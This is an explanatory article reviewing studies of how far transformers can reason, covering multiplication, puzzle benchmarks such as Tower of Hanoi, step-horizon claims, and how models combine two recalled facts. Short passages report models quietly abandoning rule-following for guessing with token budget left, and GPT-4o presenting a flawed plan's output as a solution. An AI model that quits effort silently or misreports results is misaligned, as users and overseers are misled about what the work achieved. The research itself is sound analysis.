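Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became almost perfect on new questions of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, and training it to write out the steps led to the same result. The near-perfect accuracy is less impressive because the training set contained about 80% of all possible questions of those sizes. In one test, the team kept training long after accuracy had stopped improving, at a cost of $50,000, to see whether a general method would emerge late, but none did.

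"Faith and Fate" concluded that transformers match patterns from their training data instead of applying the rules of multiplication. This fits some of the wrong answers well, because models often got the first and last digits right when the rest was wrong. The last digit of 347 × 268, for example, must be 6 because 7 × 8 = 56, and a model can learn this shortcut without being able to multiply.

The study also argues that transformers may be inherently limited on such problems because small errors build up. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects itself, a 50-step calculation is right only about 60% of the time. At 99.9% per step, this rises to 95%. So the argument depends on how reliable each step is and how well the model catches its mistakes, and training can improve both.

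The TC0 theorem also doesn't support a fixed limit here, since multiplication is in TC0. Even the two-layer transformers of Amiri and colleagues later learned to multiply binary numbers of up to 16 digits (65,535 in decimal) when they wrote out the steps. The 2023 scores reflect what those particular models had learned and should not be used to judge what current models can do.

### Can a benchmark belong to a complexity class?

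The tasks so far all have a size n that can grow, but most tests of language models are fixed lists of questions. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* tries to apply complexity classes to these tests as well. It assigns five benchmarks to classes and predicts how much written steps will help on each. It labels GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems) "P-complete", meaning as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. It labels MMLU (57 subjects from law to elementary mathematics) and ARC (science questions) "TC0", and places HumanEval (writing short programs) in between.

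The study gave three open models the questions twice, once with room for only a short answer and once with room for written reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points the written reasoning added:

| Benchmark | Assigned class | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | P-complete | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH | P-complete | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| HumanEval | In between | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |
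| MMLU | TC0 | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC | TC0 | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |

The pattern is clear. The gains stayed about as large when the study replaced the names and numbers in GSM8K-style problems, so memory of the published answers doesn't fully explain the pattern. But the labels don't explain the pattern.

Complexity classes describe problems whose inputs can be arbitrarily long. A benchmark is a fixed list of questions, so a constant-depth lookup table can store all the answers. MMLU is therefore in TC0, but so is every other finite benchmark, including GSM8K and MATH. Placing a benchmark in TC0 is informative only if someone specifies how it would extend to longer questions, and there is more than one way to do that.

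GSM8K shows how much depends on this choice. Its problems take between two and eight steps of arithmetic. If the numbers can grow but the limit of eight steps stays fixed, the whole family stays in TC0, because each operation is in TC0 and a chain of eight still has constant depth. The problems could leave TC0 only if the number of steps can grow too, and showing that they are P-complete would still require a proof. For MMLU, it is hard even to say what a larger version would be. A longer list of facts would mostly require more storage in the weights rather than more depth.

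The labels are unreliable in other ways. The study used another language model to classify individual questions, and agreement with the study's own finer labels was 0.293 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, well short of the target of 0.7 set in advance. For ARC, which the study had classed as a parity problem over a few bits, the model's labels matched the study's on 1.5% of the questions. The study acknowledges that real benchmarks mix several kinds of problem, that the models may have seen MMLU and ARC during training, and that scores of up to 95% on ARC without written steps leave little room for improvement.

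A comparison within each benchmark is more useful, because it doesn't need the classes. For Qwen-2.5-32B on GSM8K, accuracy without written steps was 54% on problems with one calculation, 54% with two or three, 18% with four to six, and 7% with seven or more (only 14 problems). With written steps, it stayed above 90% in every group. On MATH, accuracy without written steps fell similarly, from 46% to 15%. The HumanEval figures are unreliable, because the group accuracies without written steps average about 16%, while the study's overall figure for the same model and condition is 62%.

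A shortage of sequential steps could produce this decline, but a lack of depth can hardly explain why Qwen-2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, got nearly half of the one-step problems wrong. The model may never have learned to solve such problems without writing out the steps, since worked solutions in its training data usually show them. If so, longer problems would be harder for the same reason, because the model would have to do several steps in a single pass after little practice doing even one. According to the study, its design can't separate the effect of writing down intermediate results from the effect of having more computation.

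The small gain on MMLU also has a simpler explanation than TC0. A larger analysis by Sprague and colleagues, which the study cites, found that 95% of the improvement from written steps on MMLU comes from questions where the question or the model's response contains an equals sign. Most of the other questions ask for a fact, and a model that doesn't know the fact gains little from writing more.

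## Why do reasoning models fail with budget left?

A model that writes out intermediate steps is not bound by the depth limit of a single pass, and GPT-5 solved most of the formal tasks in the last section once it could do this. Models like GPT-5, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, are called reasoning models. They still fail on puzzles that take many simple steps, and some stop long before they reach their token limit. A lack of depth can hardly be the cause if every step is simple. The model may have made an error in one of the steps, or it may have stopped before finishing them.

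### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known study of such failures is by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which a team at Apple presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They used four puzzles whose size n they could adjust:

- Tower of Hanoi: move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: make n red and n blue checkers trade places along a row with one empty space.
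- River Crossing: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the same kind of model without reasoning. They also measured o3-mini's accuracy. All the models came out between December 2024 and February 2025. Each could write up to 64,000 tokens and had 25 attempts at each size. A simulator checked every move.

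On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, reasoning helped. On large ones, every model scored close to zero, so reasoning only raised the puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed. In its reasoning text, Claude often found the right solution to a small puzzle early and then went on to try wrong ones. It found the right solution to medium puzzles late, and never found it for large ones.

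The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but started to write less near the size where accuracy collapsed. Most were still far below the 64,000-token limit. The drop in length was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took the decline as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales with difficulty.

### Does the answer fit?

To solve the Tower of Hanoi with n disks, a player must move the top n − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^n − 1 moves. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimate that a model needs about eight tokens to write a move. The last three columns of the table show the chance of listing every move correctly if each move has the same chance of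 being right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 248 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 | 0% | 2% | 66% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | 0% | 0.03% | 44% |

The 64,000-token limit explains why the models fail at 13 disks, but not why they begin to fail at eight. With 13 disks, the list of moves alone exceeds the limit, so Khan and colleagues argue that the collapse is a "resource cliff" and not a limit on reasoning. With eight disks, however, the list takes only about 2,000 tokens. Even ten disks require less than half of the limit if a model spends 20,000 tokens on reasoning first. When Claude failed on ten disks, it often made its first wrong move around move 100, some 800 tokens into the list and long before the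 limit could cut the list short.

Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing, points out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three, at most five actor–agent pairs can get across, so a score of zero on six or more pairs is not evidence of poor reasoning. This is a serious mistake in the test, but it does not explain failures on smaller puzzles, such as Claude's failure with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data, which would make this a failure of learning.

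### One wrong move is enough

Khan and colleagues also raise the problem of compounding errors, as Dziri and colleagues had done for multiplication. If a model gets each move right with probability p and the errors are independent, it gets all m moves right with probability p^m. For the 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle, a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would produce a perfect list 36% of the time, and a model with 99.99% accuracy would do so 90% of the time.

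The same formula gives the longest list that a model can complete at least half the time. It is about 69 moves at 99% accuracy per move, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would look like a trivial improvement on a test of single moves, but it makes the longest list ten times as long. A sharp fall in accuracy as puzzles grow is therefore not evidence of a sharp limit in the model.

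Errors compounding at a fixed rate don't explain all of Apple's results, however. If Claude made its first mistake around move 100 on average, it would get each move right about 99% of the time. At that rate it would solve the five-disk puzzle only 73% of the time, yet it was nearly perfect there. Claude also failed before move 50 with twelve disks, even though it got past move 100 with ten. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle for ten, so the early moves were no harder. Something about the larger puzzle made Claude less reliable from the start, perhaps because it used a different method or worked less carefully.

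### With the algorithm in the prompt

Shojaee and colleagues also put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, so the model only had to follow it. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. They found this surprising because finding a solution should take much more computation than carrying one out.

The Tower of Hanoi algorithm is a standard example in programming textbooks, so the models had very likely learned it in training, and repeating it in the prompt added no new information. If so, the result means that they failed at carrying out the steps.

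Later moves in the Tower of Hanoi require no deeper computation than early ones. We can find which disk to move by counting the zeros at the end of the move number in binary. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, which ends in two zeros, so the third-smallest disk moves. A model that keeps track of the move number can find the disk for the thousandth move in the same way as for the third. Complexity theory has found no fundamental limit that prevents a transformer from listing all 1,023 moves correctly, and the results on written steps imply that suitable weights exist.

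Lawsen recommends letting models give their solution in more than one form to separate knowing an algorithm from executing it. A short program that prints the moves would show that a model knows the method. It would not show how many moves the model can carry out by itself, which Apple's test measured.

### Why would a model write less on a harder task?

According to Lawsen, Apple's results show that models have some awareness of their own context limits. If so, a model might reason less about a large puzzle because it is not going to list a thousand moves. That would be sensible for the Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks, where the full list cannot fit. Apple's data are not ideal for testing this explanation, because the team kept only responses in the requested format, which may have removed open refusals. The explanation also can't account for the failure on the River Crossing puzzle, which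 takes only 11 moves.

A task with a one-word answer avoids the problem. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) gave models a made-up grammar and a string of symbols and asked whether the grammar can produce the string. Suppose the rules are that S becomes A B, that A becomes x, and that B becomes either y or A B. Starting from S, these rules can produce "x y" and "x x y", but not "y x". The test grammars had up to 500 rules that split one symbol into two, and the strings had up to 50 symbols.

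The team ran OpenAI's models in April and May 2025. The best model, o3, scored 70.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The o4-mini model scored 59.2%, and GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 53.9%. All of them did well on small grammars and short strings but fell to near chance on the largest.

The models wrote more reasoning as the strings got longer, up to a length of about 4 to 12 symbols depending on the model, and then wrote less. At the peak, they used only about 10% of the tokens they were allowed. For the GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the responses into those that worked through the rules and those that guessed from cues such as the string's length or a missing symbol. As the strings got longer, these models switched from applying the rules to guessing, at about the same length where they began to write less.

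OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts followed the same curve, so Petty and colleagues conclude that they must be "quiet quitting" as well. That is a little too strong, because the token counts could have another explanation. The strings that the grammar cannot produce were random, and a solver can reject one as soon as it finds two neighbouring symbols that the grammar never puts together. Longer strings contain more pairs, so a clever solver could sometimes finish them sooner. But such a solver would stay accurate, and these models did not, so guessing is the more likely explanation.

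The unused tokens would probably have been enough for a full written search of a 15-symbol string, but might not have been for a 50-symbol string, even if the model skipped most of the comparisons. The standard method considers every stretch of the string and every way to split it in two. There are 20 such splits for a string of 5 symbols, 560 for 15 and 20,825 for 50, and each may have to be compared with hundreds of rules. So the models seem to have stopped early on some problems that they had room to solve, and perhaps also on others where stopping was reasonable.

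Petty and colleagues also trained two small models, Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion parameters, on grammars, strings and correct answers, but this made no significant difference. The training examples contained no worked derivations, so the models had to learn to answer immediately. Recognizing strings from arbitrary grammars of this type is at least as hard as any problem in NC1, so a model is unlikely to manage it in a single pass. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what the same models could learn to do by writing out their steps. The researchers suggest training on full derivations next.

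### A limit of 19 to 31 steps?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that making models continue doesn't help, as it should if they failed because they stopped too soon. They argue that attention can't keep track of an exact state through a long chain of steps. In their main test, the model gets a shuffled list of 8, 12 or 16 items and has to give a series of swaps between neighbouring items that puts the list into a target order. One wrong swap usually makes the whole answer wrong. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and it ranges from 1 to 60.

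They call the depth at which a model's accuracy falls to 50% its deterministic horizon. For the twelve models they tested, it was between 19 and 31. The table gives accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, with different kinds of help:

| Model | No help | Told the right depth | Told to reason for longer | With an exact solver | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 18.4% | 22.1% | 19.0% | 78.3% | 20 |
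| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 24.6% | 29.8% | 25.3% | 85.2% | 28 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 28.3% | 34.2% | 29.1% | 89.7% | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 39.7% | 45.9% | 40.4% | 93.1% | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 34.8% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 93.6% | 27 |

The theory behind the horizon is that errors don't just compound but become more frequent as the chain grows, because attention to the relevant state gets weaker. For GPT-4o, the fitted error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. The chance of getting through d steps without an error is then at most about

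exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

which reaches 50% at 22.3 steps. The squared term comes from the rising error rate. With a constant rate, an accuracy of 78% at depth 10 would imply 47% at depth 30 and 29% at depth 50. GPT-4o scored 78% at depth 10, but only 34% at depth 30 and less than 10% beyond depth 50.

Accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate would predict, but longer chains may not be the reason. Any ordering of eight items can be reached in at most 28 swaps of neighbours, because eight items form only 28 pairs. Puzzles that need more swaps must therefore have 12 or 16 items. Each step then involves a longer list, which could account for part of the apparent growth in errors.

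The word "horizon" also suggests a sharp cutoff, but accuracy falls gradually as the number of steps grows. If we require 95% accuracy instead of 50%, the same formula gives GPT-4o a horizon of 2.4 steps.

### Inability or habit?

Guo and colleagues compare their theory with the alternative that models can track the state but prefer short reasoning. They argue that, under this alternative, telling models to reason for longer should add more than 10 percentage points, and training on solutions of the right length should add at least 5. The instruction added about 0.8 points, and training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions added 0.9.

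The researchers chose these thresholds themselves. A strong habit of stopping early might survive a request to continue, so the instruction's failure is evidence against a habit only to the extent that models reasoned for longer when asked. One test did suggest a preference, because telling models the right depth added 5.7 points on average, above the 5-point threshold.

The training result is even weaker evidence of a fixed limit, because it comes from one model with 8 billion parameters trained on 5,000 examples. That may be far too few, since Saparov and colleagues needed 883 million examples to teach a six-layer transformer to search small networks. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that larger models and datasets are needed to tell a lack of capacity from a lack of data.

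The breakdown of the failed attempts is more convincing. Only 21% ended too early. In 35%, the model mixed up parts of the state, and in 27% it applied a swap incorrectly. In the rest, it repeated itself or lost track of the puzzle completely. Stopping early therefore can't be the main cause of failure on these puzzles. But the breakdown doesn't rule out that the model made mistakes because it never learned to follow the steps reliably.

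The theory provides no independent reason to expect a limit near 20 or 30 steps. Specifying an order of 16 items takes about 44 bits, while the researchers estimate that a single attention layer can read about 18,000 bits in a model of GPT-4o's assumed size. They accept that this capacity is not the constraint and say they have not proved its link to the rising error rate. They found that attention becomes more spread out with each step, but by their own calculation the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. The puzzles don't require a difficult search either. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order brings the list one step closer to the target, so a model can solve the puzzle with a simple rule.

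Some of the results also suggest that the architecture doesn't determine the horizon. o3-mini has the longest horizon, 31, ahead of the larger o3 at 29. Guo and colleagues attribute this to o3-mini's reasoning strategy, which it acquired in training. Llama-3.3-70B has a horizon of 28 and GPT-4o has one of 22, yet GPT-4o did better on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps. Among the open models, larger ones had longer horizons, but the trend comes from four models, and a formula based on parameter count fits it as well as one based on vector width.

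The Hanoi results are hard to reconcile with a general limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always got the 31 moves for five disks right, and it got past move 100 with ten disks. Both puzzles require the model to track the exact state.

Two other accounts of the work are less cautious. According to Guo and colleagues' conference slides, attention "can no longer track state" past about 20 exact steps. In a doctoral thesis with the same main title, Guo (2026) claims to prove that architecture alone sets the ceiling and that no amount of training can move it. The published experiments support only a narrower conclusion, that these twelve models often lost track of the list and that asking them to think for longer hardly helped. A universal ceiling at about 30 steps is also implausible because Li and colleagues' construction for written steps handles a chain of any length if the model's vectors grow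 slowly as the chain gets longer.

### More steps or harder steps?

A long task can be difficult because it has many steps or because the later steps are harder. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, removed the first difficulty. Their models had to recover a hidden logical formula one term at a time. At each step, the prompt contained all the correct earlier terms and 32 new examples. The examples looked random until the model worked out the effect of the earlier terms and removed it. The model could then identify the next term.

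Errors could not build up in this test, yet the smaller models still did worse at later steps. Each step required more work than the one before, which could explain the decline even if their attention wasn't fading. For each example, the model had to take into account every term known so far, which might be ten terms at one step and a hundred at a later one. The strongest models declined less, especially when they could call tools.

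*LongCoT*, by contrast, uses problems whose individual steps are easy enough for leading models. Its 2,500 problems cover chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic, and each takes tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of tokens to solve. GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. These models are among the newest in any of these studies, but both date from late 2025, so we can't infer from their scores how the models of late 2026 would do.

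A model can score below 10% even if each of its steps is very reliable. If a problem took 1,000 steps and any error made the answer wrong, a model that was right 99.77% of the time per step would solve about 10% of such problems. Real problems differ because a model can notice and repair a mistake, but also because one mistake can cause the next, as Guo and colleagues observed in their swap puzzles.

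### Tools and smaller pieces

A model that can run code doesn't have to carry out every step itself. Khan and colleagues tested o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, on River Crossing. Without tools, it failed with five pairs and a three-person boat, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, it solved the five-pair puzzle by writing a program that searched all possible crossings. It also solved a version with 20 pairs and a four-person boat, after a simulation exposed a flaw in its first plan. GPT-4o, with the same tools, ran a flawed plan for 20 pairs and presented the result as a solution.

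These are individual conversations, not a systematic test, but they show that a tool helps only if the model uses it well. The exact solver in Guo and colleagues' experiments left the model even less to do, since it supplied the solution and the model only had to pass it on. The large gain from the solver is useful for anyone building a system, but it doesn't explain why the model failed by itself.

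Another approach still has the model choose every move, but splits the work across prompts. A program gives the model the current position of the disks in a fresh prompt, asks for one move and updates the position. Old moves no longer fill the context, and an error in one reply can't mislead the model in the next unless the program accepts it. To catch errors, the program can ask for each move several times and take the most common reply.

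Voting is very effective if the errors are independent. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks needs 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would make about 1,000 mistakes with one reply per move. With the majority of three replies, the expected number of mistakes falls to about three, and the chance of a perfect solution is about 4%. With five replies per move, that chance rises to about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues reported in 2025 solving a Hanoi puzzle of more than a million steps by decomposition and voting.

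The calculation holds only if errors differ from one reply to the next. If the model always misreads a certain position, all five replies will be wrong. Someone also has to decide how to divide the task, which is easy for the Tower of Hanoi but may be the hardest part of a research project or a large program. When a task does divide neatly, though, dividing it makes the long list feasible without changing the model's weights or layers, so neither can have made the list impossible before.

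## When two-step recall fails, are layers missing or is a result not passed on?

Splitting up a task can help a model that would otherwise make a mistake somewhere in a thousand steps, but models also fail at tasks with only two steps. A model may correctly recall that the baseball player Eddie Mathews was a citizen of the United States, and that the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C. It can still name the wrong city when it has to complete "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is" without writing anything in between.

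The theorems about composing functions don't explain such failures. If the facts are in the prompt, two layers are enough to combine two of them, and the models in this section have between 28 and 80 layers. But facts in the weights can be harder to reach. Attention can read the prompt at every layer, whereas a fact stored only in the feed-forward part of layer 8 is available only there. If that fact is a country's capital and the model doesn't work out the country until layer 12, it is too late to look up the capital, however many layers are left.

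### From the player to the country to the capital

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced how models answer such questions. They built 82,020 of them from Wikidata, a public database, and tested six open models from the Llama and Pythia families. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. The researchers call the middle entity, here Lennon, the bridge entity. In the question about Mathews, it is the United States.

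The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to find where a model has worked out the bridge entity. The method takes the vector at one position and layer and inserts it into another prompt in place of the letter x. That prompt contains a few short descriptions, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", and ends with the x, so the model then describes whatever the vector represents. If the model writes about the United States, the researchers conclude that the vector encoded the United States.

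When the models answered correctly, they seemed to compute the answer in three stages. For the question about Mathews, the United States would appear in the early layers at the end of the phrase "the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of". In the middle layers, attention would carry it to the last token of the prompt, "is", where the later layers would look up the capital. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity appeared at the end of the first phrase at layer 9 on average, and the final answer appeared at the last token between layers 13 and 14.

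Being able to read an entity from a vector doesn't prove that the model uses it. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested this by swapping the bridge entity. For the prompt "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is", they replaced the representation of France at the last token with that of China, which should change the answer to "Renminbi". These swaps changed the answer as expected in 85% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 97% for Qwen2.5 7B. Replacing the relation instead, for example "official currency" with "capital", worked in about 55% of cases for both models.

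In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) measured how individual attention heads in the much older GPT-2 Large affected the result, and found a similar order. Heads that mainly affected the bridge entity tended to be in earlier layers than heads that mainly affected the final answer, although many heads affected both.

A model can also get the right answer without taking this route. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" only because its training texts often mention her and the country together. The question about Mathews has the same weakness, since Washington is a good guess when the question is about an American. Biran and colleagues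 therefore removed every question that a model could still answer with part of the first phrase missing, for instance if it completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono.

A model that could take a shortcut doesn't always do so. Yao and colleagues took two-step questions that Llama 3 8B could answer without the first relation and edited the first fact in the model's weights. In about 65% of cases, the answer changed to match the edit.

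### Sending a late vector back down

Biran and colleagues then looked at questions where a model could recall both facts separately but failed to combine them. They suspected that the model finds the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the second fact. They tested this with a method they call back-patching, in which they took the vector at one position in a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer and ran the model from there. This gives the model another chance to recall the second fact, if the early layers contain it.

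Back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position. Some of these successes may be due to chance, because a question counted as repaired if any combination of source and target layer worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. If a random disturbance produced the right answer once in 1,000 tries, and the tries were independent, a search through 496 combinations would succeed for 39% of the questions. That is the rate for Llama 3 8B when the patch was at the end of the first phrase. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so the tries are far from independent and this calculation exaggerates the role of chance. One could measure that role by counting how often the same search produces a particular wrong answer, such as Ottawa.

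Even if back-patching does repair the failure, that would not show what caused it. When a vector from layer 20 is put back in at layer 5, another 27 layers follow, so the longest chain of layers in a 32-layer model grows from 32 to 47. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching gives the model extra layers, and suggest that transformers may "run out" of them. But a vector from a later layer may also represent the country more clearly, and that might have been enough for the model to succeed without extra layers.

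Their timing data only partly support the idea of a late first step. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9 on average when the model failed, three layers later than when it succeeded. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

Even if the first step does finish too late, a transformer of the same depth could complete both steps with different weights, either by storing the capital in a later layer as well or by finding the country sooner. The failure would then be a problem of learnability, because training left the fact in the wrong place, rather than a limit on what a transformer of that depth can compute. A looped transformer could avoid the problem by finding the fact the next time it repeats its layers.

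### Lost on the way, or too weak on arrival

Yao and colleagues used the same questions to look for other causes. They divided them into three groups. In all three, the model knew both facts separately:

- Correct: the model also answered the two-step question.
- Inconsistent: it failed, but answered another two-step question with the same bridge entity and the same second fact.
- Incorrect: it failed on every question that combined this bridge entity with this second fact.

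A model in the inconsistent group might fail on Mathews but correctly name the capital of the country where the Golden Gate Bridge stands. The groups contained 1,005, 1,032 and 1,240 questions for Llama 3 8B, and 241, 252 and 275 for Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows how often Patchscopes detected each piece of information and, in brackets, the average layer at which it first appeared. Llama has 32 layers and Qwen has 28.

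| Model | Information and position | Correct | Inconsistent | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Bridge entity, end of first phrase | 63% (6.3) | 75% (6.0) | 49% (8.2) |
| Llama | Bridge entity, last token | 68% (13.2) | 60% (9.8) | 18% (21.1) |
| Llama | Second relation, last token | 67% (14.0) | 49% (13.8) | 28% (13.7) |
| Llama | Final answer, last token | 57% (18.8) | 23% (20.7) | 18% (18.0) |
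| Qwen | Bridge entity, end of first phrase | 71% (4.3) | 74% (4.7) | 47% (5.1) |
| Qwen | Bridge entity, last token | 53% (7.9) | 64% (9.5) | 19% (13.5) |
| Qwen | Second relation, last token | 76% (8.1) | 75% (10.4) | 45% (9.7) |
| Qwen | Final answer, last token | 71% (16.4) | 39% (17.4) | 25% (11.4) |

In the incorrect group, the country often seems not to reach the last token. In Llama, it appeared at the end of the first phrase in 49% of cases but at the last token in only 18%, whereas the correct group shows no such drop. When the country did reach the last token in the incorrect group, it did so late, at layer 21 on average. Yao and colleagues conclude that the model fails to pass it on.

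In the inconsistent group, information about the country reached the last token about as often as in the correct group, and in Llama it arrived more than three layers earlier on average, so a late first step can't be the usual cause of these failures. The later layers must also be able to look up the second fact, because they did so for another question. Yao and colleagues suggest that the information about the country arrives but is too weak to trigger the second lookup. This is close to a failure of circuit retrieval, since the model has the circuit it needs but this input doesn't activate it.

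The averages suggest that the models had enough layers left in the incorrect group, even when the country arrived late. In Llama's correct group, the answer appeared about six layers after the country reached the last token. In its incorrect group, the country arrived at layer 21 on average, which left 11 layers. Qwen needed about nine layers and had 14 left. If these models couldn't finish, the remaining layers probably lacked the second fact or the right input, and more layers might not have helped.

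However, Patchscopes found the final answer for only 57% of the questions that Llama answered correctly, although the answer must have been in the vector by the last layer. So when Patchscopes finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form that it can't decode.

The second relation is also harder to detect in the incorrect group. For Llama, detection fell from 67% to 28%, so the model may have lost the information that the question asked for a capital, as well as which country it was about. Nobody directly measured whether the country was "too weak" in the inconsistent group. Researchers could test this by strengthening the part of the vector that represents the country while leaving it at the same layer. If the model then answered correctly, extra layers couldn't be the reason.

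Yao and colleagues also describe a failure that fits neither explanation. When asked which country the creator of Hamlet was a citizen of, a model had "England" as its answer at around layer 27. Both steps had worked, but in the last few layers another association changed the answer to "Denmark", where the play is set. This is a single example, but it shows that a model can reach the right answer and then replace it. In such cases, passing on the first step's result earlier or adding layers would not be the obvious remedy.

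### Copying across instead of down

Yao and colleagues tested their two explanations by comparing back-patching with copying the vector from the end of the first phrase to the last token. Both methods repaired many failures. Back-patching worked better for the inconsistent group, and copying usually worked better for the incorrect group. They take this as proof that the model fails to pass on the country in the incorrect group and that the signal is weak in the inconsistent group.

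Copying a vector between positions is a better test of whether layers are missing, provided that the vector goes to the same layer or a higher one, because the copy then adds no depth. If the vector at the end of the first phrase has been through ten layers and is copied into layer 10 at the last token, 22 layers remain in a 32-layer model, just as before. A correct answer would then show that those 22 layers were enough and that the model had failed to pass the necessary information to the last token. If the vector is also moved to a lower layer, the copy adds depth, which is the same problem that back-patching has.

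The copied vector may also contain more than the country. "The capital of" comes before Mathews's name, so the model can already use those words at the end of the first phrase and may have worked out "Washington" there. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, could often read the final answer from the vector at the first entity in the question (the equivalent of Mathews's name). Copying the vector could therefore pass on the finished answer, and if it did, success would not show whether the later layers can do the second lookup.

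Taking the vector from a separate prompt, "the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of", would avoid this, because that prompt doesn't mention a capital. If the model then named Washington, the later layers must have looked it up. If the vector also weren't moved to a lower layer, copying it would distinguish a result that wasn't passed on from missing layers much better than back-patching does. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the new vector also replaces whatever the last token had already collected, including the relation.

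Having the model write down the bridge entity is an even more effective repair, but it doesn't show whether layers were missing or a result wasn't passed on. Writing "United States" first gives the model more depth, but it also makes the country prominent and puts it right next to where the model needs it.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

Both explanations assume that the model finds the country first and the capital second. Liu and colleagues question this. They applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps and compared when the first bridge entity appeared at the first entity in the question with when the final answer appeared at the last token. For Llama 3 8B, they counted the questions where the answer came first:

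| Steps in the question | Questions where both could be detected | Answer appeared before the first bridge entity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% |

They call this layer-order inversion and say it doesn't occur for two-step questions. That is true of the average layers, but more than a third of the individual two-step questions show it. Across the averages, only Llama 3 on four-step questions had the answer at an earlier layer (4.2) than the first bridge entity (5.6). The averages for GPT-J, the other model in the study, showed no inversion at any number of steps.

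Data from Biran and colleagues weakly suggest the same effect. In three of their six models, the final answer appeared at the last token in an earlier layer, on average, than the bridge entity did there, even when the model answered correctly. Patchscopes doesn't detect both entities every time, so the two averages cover different sets of questions and can't show how often the answer appeared first on individual questions.

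Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with two routes that operate together. On one, the model works through the steps. On the other, the wording of the question makes a likely answer available directly, before the model has worked out the entities in between. The chance of a correct answer is then roughly

P(correct) ≈ S · p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ + D · q

where S and D are the chances of taking the step-by-step and direct routes, pᵢ is the chance of getting step i right, and q is the chance that the direct answer is right. Their full formula has a further term for other routes.

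This formula also suggests a simpler reason why inversion becomes more common with more steps. Suppose a model works step by step half the time and answers directly the other half, gets each step right 80% of the time and gets 30% of its direct answers right. On two-step questions, direct answers make up 32% of its correct answers. On four-step questions, they make up 42%, because the step-by-step route fails more often. Since the inversion figures come only from questions the model answered correctly, inversion could become more common even if the model treated long and short questions the same way.

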